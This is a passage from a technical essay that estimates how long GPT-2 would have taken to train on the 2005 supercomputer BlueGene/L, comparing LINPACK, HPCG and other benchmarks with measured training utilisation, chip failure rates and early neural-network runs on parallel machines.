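**Tuning** can make as much difference as any of these. According to Netlib, ASCI White, an IBM machine at Livermore, reached 4.9 TFLOP/s in 2000 and 7.2 in 2001 with the same 7,424 processors, raising its efficiency from 44% to 65%. The second run also used a problem about 20% larger in N, but that alone would hardly explain a gain of nearly half. The first LINPACK result for a new machine may therefore be well below what it can do.

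Further down the rankings, an efficiency figure may not describe a real run. Seventeen clusters in the November 2005 list have exactly the same LINPACK result, 3,755 GFLOP/s, although they have between 1,000 and 3,200 processors. Somebody probably measured one configuration, and the result was reused for similar machines. The largest cluster, at a British bank, appears to have an efficiency of 19%, and the smallest 61%. For estimates about less famous machines, it helps to check that the list gives a problem size, which it does for only one of these seventeen.

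### LINPACK as a guide to training speed

For work that is mostly matrix multiplication, the LINPACK result is a better starting point than the peak. It includes the losses inside each chip and much of the time lost to communication. It also shows that the machine worked as a whole and that somebody had written a fast matrix multiplication program for it. An estimate based on the CM-5's peak would have been too optimistic by at least a factor of two, as the LINPACK result would have shown. Dongarra and colleagues call LINPACK numbers "a good correction of peak performance", but warn that some common applications may not reach that speed.

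Using BlueGene/L's LINPACK performance instead of its peak raises the estimated training time from 32 days to 41. The LINPACK result also shows that the hardware could multiply matrices on all 131,072 cores at three quarters of peak. If training had run at 3% of peak, the cause would have to be some difference between training and LINPACK.

One difference between training and LINPACK is the amount of arithmetic in each problem. An update of GPT-2 takes 4.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and must finish before the next can start. A LINPACK problem with the same amount of arithmetic would have about 194,000 equations. BlueGene/L's record run had 1.77 million, and even the runs on machines with 2,048 cores had 233,000. The Earth Simulator, with a ninth of BlueGene/L's peak, would have run at less than half its maximum LINPACK speed on 194,000 equations. Training divides up differently from LU factorisation, so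 this comparison doesn't give a training speed for BlueGene/L. It does show that BlueGene/L reached 76% of peak on a problem far larger than any single step of training GPT-2.

Programmers also put more effort into LINPACK than into most software. The operators can choose the strip width, the shape of the processor grid and the way processors pass on their strips, try many combinations and submit the best result. The manufacturer supplies the matrix multiplication routine, tuned for that processor. A group training a language model in 2005 could have used the same routine, but it would have had to write and tune the rest itself.

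On recent machines, LINPACK results can instead underestimate training speed, because LINPACK requires 64-bit accuracy and training doesn't. Dongarra gives LineShine a 16-bit peak of about 11 million TFLOP/s. At 30% utilisation it would train at 3.3 million TFLOP/s, 1.5 times its LINPACK result. This doesn't apply to BlueGene/L, since using shorter numbers didn't raise its peak.

The computer engineer Gordon Bell gave a rule of thumb for how much slower than LINPACK real programs ran on the machines of the early 1990s. His *Ultracomputers* (1992) treats LINPACK as the best case for a highly parallel program and puts large, well-written applications at a quarter to a half of its speed. At least one program on BlueGene/L falls within this range. According to InformationWeek's *IBM Supercomputer Hits New Top Speed As Competition Looms*, ddcMD, which simulated the solidification of the metal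 tantalum atom by atom, sustained 101.5 TFLOP/s for more than seven hours. That is 36% of BlueGene/L's LINPACK result and 28% of its peak.

Bell's rule gives 70 to 140 TFLOP/s for GPT-2, and a training time of 82 to 165 days. The placeholder of 30% utilisation gives 105 days, which is within this range. But Bell had scientific programs in mind, and few of them spend as much of their arithmetic on matrix multiplication as training does, so a well-tuned training program might have run at more than half the LINPACK speed.

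## What other benchmarks show on the same machines

HPC Challenge is a set of benchmarks that includes LINPACK and tests that depend much more on memory or the network. Its results for BlueGene/L come from the full machine, with one copy of each program running on each of the 65,536 chips. The last column below gives each speed divided by the theoretical peak.

| Test | What the program does | Result | Share of peak |
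|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK | Solves 1,572,863 equations | 259.2 TFLOP/s | 71% |
| DGEMM | Multiplies matrices on each chip separately | 2.31 GFLOP/s per chip | 41% |
| Local FFT | Calculates a Fourier transform on each chip separately | 0.21 GFLOP/s per chip | 3.8% |
| STREAM triad | Combines long lists of numbers on each chip separately | 2.44 GB/s per chip | 3.6% |
| Global FFT | Calculates one Fourier transform across all chips | 2.23 TFLOP/s | 0.6% |

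The fastest program ran more than 100 times as fast as the slowest. The LINPACK figure is lower than the 280.6 TFLOP/s in the TOP500 list, at least partly because this run solved a smaller problem.

DGEMM measures matrix multiplication in 64-bit arithmetic. Its 41% is misleadingly low, probably because it used only one of each chip's two cores. DGEMM's 2.31 GFLOP/s is 83% of one core's peak of 2.8 GFLOP/s, and LINPACK, which is almost entirely matrix multiplication, reached 3.96 GFLOP/s per chip in the same record. The multiplication routine came from IBM's standard library, which a group training a model in 2005 could also have used.

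The STREAM triad multiplies one list of numbers by a constant, adds a second list and stores the result. It uses each number once, so caches can't speed it up. The chip must move three numbers, or 24 bytes, for every two FLOP, so the measured bandwidth of 2.44 GB/s allows only 0.2 GFLOP/s. That bandwidth is less than half the 5.5 GB/s in the chip's specification.

A Fourier transform breaks a signal down into frequencies and does little arithmetic per number. The global version also has to redistribute the data among all the chips several times, and each chip ran it at about a sixth of the speed it reached when doing a transform of its own. The whole calculation took 23 seconds, about 18 of which were probably spent redistributing data, judging by the times of the separate steps.

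In the network tests, bandwidth depended heavily on which chips exchanged data. When every chip sent data to the next one in order, each had a bandwidth of 185 MB/s. With randomly chosen partners, this fell to 11 MB/s. A short message between two chips took 6 microseconds on average, long enough for a chip to do 33,000 FLOP at its peak. A training program that mostly passed data between neighbours could therefore have run far faster than one that sent data across the whole machine.

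### HPCG, a benchmark that depends on memory

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves linear equations too, but its matrix is sparse, meaning nearly all the entries are zero. Such matrices are common in simulations where each point in space affects only the points around it. The program stores only the nonzero entries. It starts with a guess at the solution and repeatedly improves it, multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers each time.

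HPCG uses each stored matrix entry for one multiplication and one addition, then has to fetch the next entry from memory, while LINPACK can do hundreds of FLOP with each number it fetches. HPCG's rules also require 64-bit numbers throughout and forbid compressing the matrix, so operators can't reduce the memory traffic.

The scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The shares of peak come from HPCG's November 2025 list, except LineShine's, which is its score divided by its listed peak.

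| Machine | LINPACK result in PFLOP/s | HPCG result in PFLOP/s | HPCG share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.3% |

Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's LINPACK speed but 92% of its HPCG speed, because Fugaku's memory is fast relative to its arithmetic. Across the 129 machines in the 2025 list, HPCG speed ranges from 0.3% to 5.6% of peak. The current successor to the original Earth Simulator has the highest percentage.

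A machine can also reach a high share of its peak because the peak is low. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine with Nvidia B200 chips, reaches 2.5%, while the machines with H100s all reach 1% or less. The B200 has faster memory than the H100, but it also has a lower 64-bit peak, which raises the percentage without making any program faster.

HPCG didn't exist in 2005. BlueGene/L's STREAM result suggests that it would have reached at most several percent of its peak.

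### Where training lies between the two

Training should be much closer to LINPACK than to HPCG, because a chip that fetches a parameter can do two FLOP with it for every token in its batch. BlueGene/L needed about eight FLOP per fetched number, so four tokens would be enough and 100 would be ample. (Running a finished model for a single user is more like HPCG, since the program produces one token at a time and does only two FLOP per parameter.)

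Training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L is difficult because each update has only eight tokens per chip, and a chip can't hold the whole model. If each group of 64 chips shared one copy of the model, each copy would process 512 tokens per update, which allows about 1,000 FLOP per parameter fetched in the forward pass. But the chips in a group would have to send more messages to exchange intermediate results.

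Some steps of training do resemble HPCG, such as the 0.2% of the FLOP that took 39% of the time in Ivanov and colleagues' BERT layer. BlueGene/L's own benchmark results give a rough idea of what these steps would have cost there. Suppose that matrix multiplication ran at 83% of peak, as in DGEMM, and everything else at 3.6%, as in the STREAM triad. Relative to a run at peak speed, the time would be:

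0.998 / 0.83 + 0.002 / 0.036 ≈ 1.26

That is 79% of peak, with the slow steps taking only about 4% of the time. If those steps ran at 0.6% of peak, as slow as the global Fourier transform, the whole calculation would still reach 65% of peak. So slow memory is unlikely to have pushed training on BlueGene/L down to a few percent of peak.

The network could have done so. The calculation above leaves out communication, but training needs a lot of it because the copies of the model have to combine their corrections to the parameters after every update. LINPACK operators enlarge the problem to reduce the share of time spent on communication. Doing the same in training would mean processing more data per update, which could change the resulting model.

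### Prize-winning programs on BlueGene/L

Complete applications include this communication, so they are a useful check. Two of BlueGene/L's applications won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award. One was ddcMD, the simulation of solidifying tantalum that ran at 28% of peak. It calculates forces between nearby atoms, which doesn't involve the large matrix multiplications that suit the hardware best.

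The other, Qbox, is more like training because it relies heavily on matrix multiplication, though it also needs Fourier transforms. It simulates materials by calculating the quantum states of their electrons. Qbox reportedly sustained about 207 TFLOP/s, or 56% of peak. That would be about three quarters of the LINPACK result, well above the quarter to a half in Bell's rule of thumb. At that speed, training GPT-2 would take 56 days.

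A first attempt at training a language model on 131,072 cores would probably have achieved lower utilisation than Qbox. Training has no Fourier transforms, which might have helped, but the Qbox team could choose a problem that suited the machine, and teams that win this prize have usually done a lot of tuning. I would treat 56% as an optimistic but believable utilisation for BlueGene/L, and ddcMD's 28% as evidence that the 30% placeholder isn't especially pessimistic.

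### Machines that run faster with fewer bits

HPL-MxP is a version of LINPACK that drops the requirement for 64-bit arithmetic for most of the work. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe the procedure:

1. The program generates a matrix that it can factorise safely without swapping rows.
2. It carries out the LU factorisation in a short format, typically with 16-bit numbers, and uses the factors to find an approximate solution.
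3. It improves this solution in 64-bit arithmetic, using an iterative method called GMRES, until it is as accurate as LINPACK requires.

The score is the standard LINPACK operation count divided by the total time, including the time for the improvements. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that this isn't a traditional FLOP/s figure, because the operations use different formats at different stages.

TOP500 lists El Capitan at 16.7 EFLOP/s (millions of TFLOP/s) on HPL-MxP, 9.2 times its LINPACK result. The ratio is 11.5 for Aurora and 8.4 for Frontier. It is only 3.6 for LineShine, which has no accelerators and ranks fourth on HPL-MxP, although it ranks first on both LINPACK and HPCG. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* concludes that LineShine is not a world-leading machine for training AI. The HPL-MxP ranking supports that, but the scores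 are probably too high to use as training speeds. LineShine's 7.92 EFLOP/s is 72% of its 16-bit peak, while Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large training runs.

A LINPACK result can greatly understate training speed, as it does for Microsoft's Eagle, a machine with Nvidia H100 chips that achieved 561 PFLOP/s on LINPACK. The blog post *Colossus versus El Capitan* puts the 64-bit peak of an H100 at 60 TFLOP/s or more. The chip's peak in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, is about 990 TFLOP/s.

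If Eagle's LINPACK efficiency is about 66%, like Frontier's, the machine has roughly 14,000 H100s. At 30–50% utilisation in BF16, they would train at 4.2 to 7 EFLOP/s, between 7 and 13 times the LINPACK result. Even if every chip had run LINPACK at its full 60 TFLOP/s, training at 30% utilisation would be about five times as fast. Based on Eagle's LINPACK result, training GPT-3 would take an estimated six and a half days, but the actual run might take 13 to 21 hours.

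Some AI clusters have no LINPACK result. *Colossus versus El Capitan* calculates that xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s at the time, had a nominal 64-bit peak of 6 EFLOP/s, more than twice El Capitan's. Owners may not consider a ranking worth the effort, or their network may not be good enough for a high score. Estimates for such machines have to start from the 16-bit peak.

The LINPACK result therefore limits training speed only on machines that run no faster at lower precision. BlueGene/L is one such machine, since its peak is the same in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Even there, the result is only a practical limit, because a single chip could multiply matrices at a higher share of its peak than the whole machine reached on LINPACK.

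### Emulated 64-bit arithmetic

The Ozaki scheme complicates the use of LINPACK results from the newest machines, because it produces 64-bit matrix products on hardware built for 8-bit numbers. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) describes a version for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The program scales the matrices to whole numbers, divides every entry by each of at least 12 numbers and keeps only the remainders. These are small enough to split into pairs of FP8 numbers, which the chip can multiply without rounding errors. The program then reconstructs the full product from the results. Each divisor requires three FP8 matrix multiplications, so one 64-bit matrix multiplication takes at least 36.

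Emulating 64-bit arithmetic is worthwhile on chips with very little 64-bit hardware. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) puts Nvidia's B300 at about 1.3 TFLOP/s in native 64-bit arithmetic and calculates that emulation could reach about 135 TFLOP/s. For the newer Rubin chip, Nvidia gives figures of about 33 TFLOP/s native and 200 TFLOP/s emulated. Nvidia added this kind of emulation to its matrix library in October 2025. A LINPACK run on B300s that achieved a tenth of the modelled speed would have an apparent efficiency of about 1,000% relative to the native peak.

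The TOP500 rules require 64-bit operations and exclude methods that calculate a solution with fewer bits and then refine it, so HPL-MxP results don't count. They also exclude programs that emulate floating-point arithmetic "in software using integer arithmetic", such as versions of the Ozaki scheme that run on 8-bit integer units. The emulation rule doesn't mention FP8, a floating-point format, but the 64-bit requirement seems to exclude FP8 versions of the scheme too.

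AMD, which sells a chip with fast native 64-bit arithmetic, argues that emulating 64-bit arithmetic suits less than 10% of supercomputing workloads and triples memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). LINPACK would be among the programs that benefit from emulation, but its result would then depend mainly on a machine's 8-bit speed. It would predict performance on most scientific programs less well, though it might predict training performance better.

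## What measured training runs achieve

Developers of large models often publish how fast their training runs went. These figures are the most direct evidence of training speed, and developers usually express them as utilisation. Google researchers proposed the current measure, MFU, in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. For a run on many chips it is:

**utilisation = tokens per second × FLOP per token / (chips × theoretical peak per chip)**

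Meta reported training LLaMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, at about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. At six FLOP per parameter, each token takes 390 billion FLOP, so each chip did 148 TFLOP/s of useful work. That is 47.5% of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives a utilisation of 49.46% for the same run. The six-FLOP rule omits attention, which would account for about this difference in a model of this size.

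The calculation requires only a time measurement and a description of the model. It can also be reversed to estimate training speed from an assumed utilisation. If BlueGene/L had trained GPT-2 at 30% utilisation, it would have processed about 11,900 tokens per second, or one token every five and a half seconds for each of its 65,536 chips.

### Similar percentages that measure something else

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes MFU from hardware utilisation, which also counts the arithmetic that programs repeat to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two FLOP per parameter per token to the usual six, so hardware utilisation is a third higher than MFU.

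Korthikanti and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the repetition. On 2,240 A100s, their method raised MFU for a 530-billion-parameter model from 42.1% to 54.2%. With full repetition, an MFU of 42.1% corresponds to a hardware utilisation of about 56%, so the chips did arithmetic at roughly the same rate in both cases. Training was 29% faster because less of the arithmetic was repeated.

BlueGene/L could probably have trained GPT-2 without recomputing the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them for one update would take about 8.5 TB, a quarter of the machine's memory, according to the memory formula in the same paper, adjusted for FP32.

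The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display for Nvidia chips is the share of time in which the chip is running any program, however little arithmetic the program does. In Ivanov and colleagues' BERT test, a monitor would have shown the chip as busy even during the slow steps that do hardly any arithmetic. A chip can show 95% utilisation with an MFU of 20%, so GPU utilisation is unsuitable for estimating training time.

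Some teams also report their speed as a share of a maximum lower than the theoretical peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of language models trained on filtered data, reports 558 TFLOP/s per H100 chip. That is 56% of the theoretical peak, but 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, a published estimate of the fastest an H100 can multiply matrices in practice. The 70% helps in judging how well the software works, but calculations of training time must use the 56%.

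### Tests on one to eight chips

Small tests leave out the network between machines, so they measure performance only within a chip or a single server. Hobbhahn, whose results Epoch AI uses in its guide, trained 13 image-recognition models on one Nvidia P100, timed them and counted their operations with several tools. Most had a utilisation between 30% and 75%. Processing one image at a time was much less efficient than processing a batch.

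The results for two networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet, were about 4%. Hobbhahn suspects that the profiler miscounted a type of layer that both use. The profiler made other mistakes too, such as counting a single operation 16 times in one network, and its count for a batch of 64 images was not always 64 times its count for one.

The remaining percentages depend on the assumption that the software used 16-bit numbers. If it used 32-bit numbers, the percentages would all double, and the highest would be 150%, which is impossible. The test is therefore decent evidence that a single chip can exceed 30% of its peak performance, but weak evidence for any exact figure.

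In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues compared training times calculated from specifications with times based on measurements. They tested models, including five sizes of the Pythia language models, on four types of Nvidia chip in groups of one to eight. For the calculated time, they divided the training compute by the theoretical peak. For the measured time, they ran three forward and backward passes and three parameter updates, then extrapolated to the whole run.

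With default software settings, the calculated times for the Pythia models were too short by a factor of six on average, which is a utilisation of about 17%. The researchers then tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods for each case, along with faster routines for the main steps. The best settings were on average 4.3 times as fast as the defaults. Among the memory-saving combinations, the best was 2.3 times as fast as the median and 4.7 times as fast as the worst.

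The tuned times look too short, however. By the paper's count, training the Pythia model with a billion parameters takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and four A100s running at their full peak would need 18 days. The tuned time is also 18 days, which would mean a utilisation of nearly 100%. For the smallest Pythia model on four RTX 3090s, a consumer chip, the tuned time is six days, but training would take at least about twelve days at the peak the paper lists. Some of the operation counts, listed peaks or extrapolated times must be wrong.

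The default settings give more believable results. The billion-parameter model would take 41 days on the four A100s, which is 43% utilisation, while a model with 410 million parameters reaches about 13% on a single A100. The study shows most clearly how much performance depends on software. Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, found the same when experienced people did the tuning. On identical hardware, the best configuration they found for one training framework ran up to three times slower than the best for another.

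### Large runs from 2020 to 2026

The table lists utilisation for large training runs, with the useful speed per chip where the sources allow a calculation.

| Model | Year | Chips | Utilisation | Useful TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100s | 25% | 31 |
| GShard | 2020 | Google TPUs | 39% | – |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 992 A100s | about 35% | 108 |
| LaMDA | 2022 | Google TPUs | 56.5% | – |
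| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 49% | 154 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192 H100s | 43% | 430 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, long passages | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 38% | 380 |
| Deep Ignorance models | 2025 | 128 H100s | 56% | 558 |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 B300s | 21% | 473 |

Epoch AI collected the figures for GPT-3 and for Google's language models GShard and LaMDA. The GPT-3 figure is second-hand, from a paper that Google researchers and others published a year after OpenAI trained the model. The Llama 3.1 figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

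*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports up to 147 TFLOP/s per chip for OPT-175B, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3. That is 47% of the A100's peak, but it probably counts a forward pass that is repeated during training. Meta put the total work at 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. With 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, that is close to the 4.2 × 10²³ given by eight FLOP per parameter per token, which includes the repeated pass. Six FLOP, which excludes it, would give 3.15 × 10²³. Without the repeated pass, utilisation falls to about 35%.

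The same correction probably applies to a well-known 2021 result cited by Epoch AI, in which a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft reached 43–52% utilization on large language models. The team's formula for training time also uses eight FLOP per parameter per token, so its MFU was more likely 32–39%. Combining an uncorrected figure like this with a count of six FLOP per parameter per token gives a training time that is a quarter too short.

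Beam, a language model from the company Reflection, has the lowest utilisation in the table, with an average of 18% when slow periods after restarts are included. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives medians of 13.7% and 7.7% for later training phases with longer passages. These later figures are low partly because the report leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which was about 2% of the total in the main phase but takes a larger share as passages get longer.

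### Why newer chips need not score higher

A B300 training Beam did slightly more useful work per second than an H100 training Llama 3.1, but its utilisation was half as high because its 16-bit peak is more than twice the H100's. Utilisation rises with a new generation of chips only if training speed increases by a larger factor than peak speed, and training speed depends on memory, networks and software as well as arithmetic.

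Network speeds have grown far more slowly than arithmetic speeds. Each of Beam's chips could send 50 GB/s to chips in other racks, so at peak speed it would do 45,000 FLOP for each byte sent. Within a rack, it would do about 2,500. A BlueGene/L chip at peak speed would do only about 30 for each byte sent to its neighbour.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Training Workloads on Alibaba-PAI*, show how much a slow network can delay training. They analysed tens of thousands of training jobs run on Alibaba's chips in the winter of 2018–19. Most of the large jobs ran on servers connected by 25 Gb/s Ethernet. Communication took about 62% of the time when each job was weighted by its number of chips. They calculated this share from the size of each job's transfers and computations, assuming that the hardware ran at 70% of its capacity and that communication and computation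 never overlapped, so the real share may have been lower. By the same model, Ethernet with four times the bandwidth would have made the jobs 1.7 times as fast on average.

Utilisation also depends on the model's design. Beam is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the 256 groups of parameters in a layer. A token uses 23.4 billion of the model's 501.3 billion parameters, which saves a lot of arithmetic, but the program has to send tokens to whichever chips hold the right groups. A developer may accept lower utilisation in return for fewer FLOP. LLaMA, OPT-175B and GPT-2 use every parameter for every token, so their utilisation is a better guide than Beam's to what GPT-2 would achieve on an old machine.

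A larger cluster can also lower utilisation. Each training update of Llama 3.1 used 16 million tokens, which is about 2,000 per chip on 8,192 chips and 1,000 per chip on 16,384. Utilisation was five percentage points lower on the larger cluster, but the passages were also 16 times as long, so the extra chips may not explain the whole drop.

New hardware also needs new software. Reflection's engineers found that one routine for rescaling numbers was using parts of the chip that the communication software needed. Replacing the routine shortened each training step by 10%. They could find this conflict only by studying a real run on the new chips.

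### The estimators' rules of thumb

Researchers who estimate training compute usually don't know a run's utilisation, so they assume a standard value. The last column applies these values to GPT-2 on BlueGene/L, with no allowance for breakdowns.

| Source | Assumed utilisation | Training time in days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 33% | 96 |
| Draft report on AI timelines, little tuning | 10% | 315 |
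| Draft report on AI timelines, large tuned runs | 25% | 126 |
| Epoch AI in 2022, language models | 30% | 105 |
| Epoch AI in 2022, other networks | 40% | 79 |
| Epoch AI's current documentation | 30–50% | 63–105 |
| Wani and colleagues, 2026, H100s | 38–43% | 73–83 |
| Wani and colleagues, 2026, older A-series chips | 25–35% | 90–126 |

OpenAI assumed 33% of peak performance in *AI and Compute*, its analysis of how fast training compute was growing. Epoch AI lists this figure alongside the draft report's two, which it describes as subjective estimates. In 2022, Epoch AI chose a lower value for language models than for other neural networks, reasoning that a model too large for one chip has to pass more data between chips. It also considered more than 75% very unlikely, even on a single chip.

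Measurements have since supported the 30–50% range for models that use all their parameters. Most runs in the earlier table fall within it, though GPT-3 is below it and two runs are above. A team that doesn't tune its software could do much worse, since default settings averaged 17%. The draft report's 10% for little tuning is therefore not unreasonably low.

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, took their H100 range from Llama 3.1 and assumed "a slightly lower" utilisation for older chips. There is little evidence for that discount. LLaMA reached 49% on A100s, and Korthikanti and colleagues reached 54%, both higher than the Llama 3.1 figures for H100s. A slower chip doesn't necessarily reach a smaller share of its own peak. Extending the discount back to 2005 would lower BlueGene/L's estimated performance without good evidence.

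### Availability and the OPT-175B run

Utilisation is measured while a run is in progress, so it excludes time lost to interruptions. Zhang and colleagues logged these interruptions while training OPT-175B. Over two months, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced over 100 machines in this way, though the run needed only 124 at a time, assuming eight chips in each.

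The team also lost work that the hardware had done correctly. Several times, the model's errors suddenly grew instead of shrinking, so the team went back to an earlier copy of the model and continued with smaller changes to the parameters.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the training time as 793.5 hours, or 33 days. The run lasted 63 calendar days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, so availability was 52% (33/63).

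That figure is less certain than it looks. At 147 TFLOP/s per chip, 1,024 chips would take exactly 793.5 hours to do 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP, so somebody probably calculated the hours instead of adding them up from the log. 147 TFLOP/s was also the highest speed of the run. If the chips often ran more slowly, they were computing for more than 33 days, and some of the apparent downtime was slow training.

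The split doesn't matter for calendar time. Over the 63 days, the 992 chips did useful work at an average of 19% of their theoretical peak. At 19% of its own peak, BlueGene/L would have taken about 170 days to train GPT-2.

Beam's developers measured availability directly, as the share of time spent on steps that remained part of the final run, and found it was 77% over 21.9 days. They used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and the run recovered from interruptions 103 times, or about once every five hours. The median recovery took under ten minutes, but the chips then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal utilisation. In 19 cases the run crashed again before returning to full speed. Fixes to the software and the failure alerts raised availability to 92% for the last fifth of the steps. Multiplying 77% by the average utilisation of 18% gives useful work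 at 14% of peak.

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) points out that one day on 4,096 A100s equals more than 11 years of use for a single chip. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Llama 3.1's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. BLOOM, another large language model, had one or two chip failures a week on 384 A100s. Per chip, these two rates are similar, at one interruption for every 1,300 to 2,700 days of use.

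If BlueGene/L's 65,536 chips had failed as often as the H100s did, the machine would have stopped about every 42 minutes. It was more reliable than that, since it completed a LINPACK run of 3.7 hours and a tantalum simulation of more than seven. Multiplying the per-chip failure rate of an AI cluster by the number of chips in an old supercomputer is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how often the supercomputer would fail. BlueGene/L's chips were much simpler than H100s and ran at low clock rates, which probably made them more reliable.

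### Applying these figures to a machine from 2005

Measured training runs on several generations of chips from two designers, using clusters of 128 to 16,384 chips, exceeded 35% of theoretical peak. So training doesn't inherently use only a few percent of a machine's peak, as HPCG does, which removes one reason to expect such low utilisation on BlueGene/L. But developers who have tuned their software well are more likely to publish their utilisation, so the typical run may be less efficient than the published ones. The percentages are shares of theoretical peak, so applying them to a LINPACK result would count some of the same losses twice.

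Using 30–50% utilisation for BlueGene/L assumes that it would have lost about as much of its peak performance as an AI cluster does, though for different reasons. Its memory was faster relative to its arithmetic. A BlueGene/L chip could do only about four FLOP in the time it took to fetch one 32-bit number, compared with 44 for the chips in Alibaba's cluster. BlueGene/L would therefore have lost less time on steps with little arithmetic, which is a reason to expect higher utilisation.

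The software is a reason to expect lower utilisation. Even Khandelwal and colleagues' default settings included a modern training library, which a team in 2005 would not have had. Modern developers also have years of shared experience in dividing a model among chips. Ding and colleagues found a threefold difference in speed between frameworks. If the 2005 team's program had been three times slower than a well-tuned one at 45% utilisation, its utilisation would have been 15% and the run would have taken 210 days.

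The largest difference is the number of tokens per chip. OPT-175B and Llama 3.1 had about 2,000 tokens per chip in each update, or 1,000 on the larger Llama cluster, while GPT-2 on the full BlueGene/L would have had eight. No run in the table spread a model's work nearly so thinly, so none is a test of whether 65,536 chips could have trained GPT-2 efficiently. Training runs on government and university supercomputers, some of which also have tens of thousands of small processors, come closer to such a test.

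## Neural networks trained on supercomputers, then and now

Researchers have trained neural networks on large parallel computers since the 1980s. Some teams published their training speed and enough detail to work out the machine's theoretical peak, so we can calculate what share of that peak they achieved on general-purpose or scientific hardware. The last column of the table uses each share to estimate how long GPT-2 would take to train on BlueGene/L, assuming 10²¹ FLOP of training compute and no breakdowns.

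| Machine | Year | What the network did | Parameters | Training speed | Peak | Share of peak | GPT-2 on BlueGene/L, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF11 | 1989 | Pronounced English text | 13,826 | 3.8 GFLOP/s | 7.1 GFLOP/s | 54% | 59 |
| Bunyip | 2000 | Read Japanese characters | 1.73 million | 163 GFLOP/s | 431 GFLOP/s | 38% | 83 |
| Cori | 2017 | Found storms in climate data | 79 million | 13.3 PFLOP/s | 59 PFLOP/s | 22% | 140 |
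| Cori | 2017 | Classified particle collisions | 0.6 million | 11.4 PFLOP/s | 59 PFLOP/s | 19% | 163 |

GPT-2 has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks. Each network also fit in the memory of a single processor or server, so none of the teams had to split a model, whereas a team training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would have had to.

### Connections per second and IBM's GF11

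In the 1980s, researchers often gave training speeds in connections per second. A connection is a link between two units of a network and has one adjustable parameter, called its weight. The speed is:

**connections per second = connections in the network × training examples processed / time**

Training usually takes six FLOP per connection, as it does per parameter of GPT-2, so multiplying a speed in connections per second by six gives an approximate speed in FLOP/s. Witbrock and Zagha (1989) warn in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* that the unit had no standard definition. Some researchers counted only the forward pass, so their figures should be multiplied by two instead of six.

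GF11 was an experimental IBM machine designed for particle physics calculations. It had 566 processors with a peak of 20 million FLOP/s each, or about 11 GFLOP/s in total. In August 1989, only 356 of them worked and could communicate without errors. Witbrock and Zagha used those 356 to train NETTALK, a network that learns to pronounce written English, at 901 million connections per second.

At six FLOP per connection, that would be 5.4 GFLOP/s, or 76% of the 7.1 GFLOP/s peak of the working processors. But six is too many for this network. Connections that start at the network's input have no preceding layer to pass errors back to, so they take only four FLOP. They make up 88.5% of the connections in NETTALK, which gives an average of:

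0.885 × 4 + 0.115 × 6 ≈ 4.23 FLOP per connection

The training speed was therefore 3.8 GFLOP/s, or 54% of peak. GPT-2 has 48 layers, so the same correction would hardly change its operation count.

Memory could have kept GF11 well below 54% of peak. Each processor's main memory could start only one transfer every four cycles, and the forward pass does only two FLOP with each weight. If the program had fetched every weight again for each example, the forward pass could have reached at most 50% of peak and the backward pass 33%. Witbrock and Zagha instead copied about a thousand weights at a time into a small, fast memory and used them for several examples.

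The processors then did an addition or multiplication in 97–99% of cycles in the forward pass and 85–99% in the backward pass. This took careful tuning, since the first version of a routine typically ran at less than half the best possible speed.

Communication caused much of the remaining loss. Every processor had its own copy of the network and its own examples, and the processors had to add up their weight changes before each update. Witbrock and Zagha tried connecting the processors in a ring and in a tree for this step. In the ring, each processor passed numbers to its neighbour, so the number of steps grew with the number of processors. In the tree, processors combined their sums in pairs, so doubling the number of processors added only one step. With 256 processors, training ran at 180 million connections per second with the ring and 753 million with the tree.

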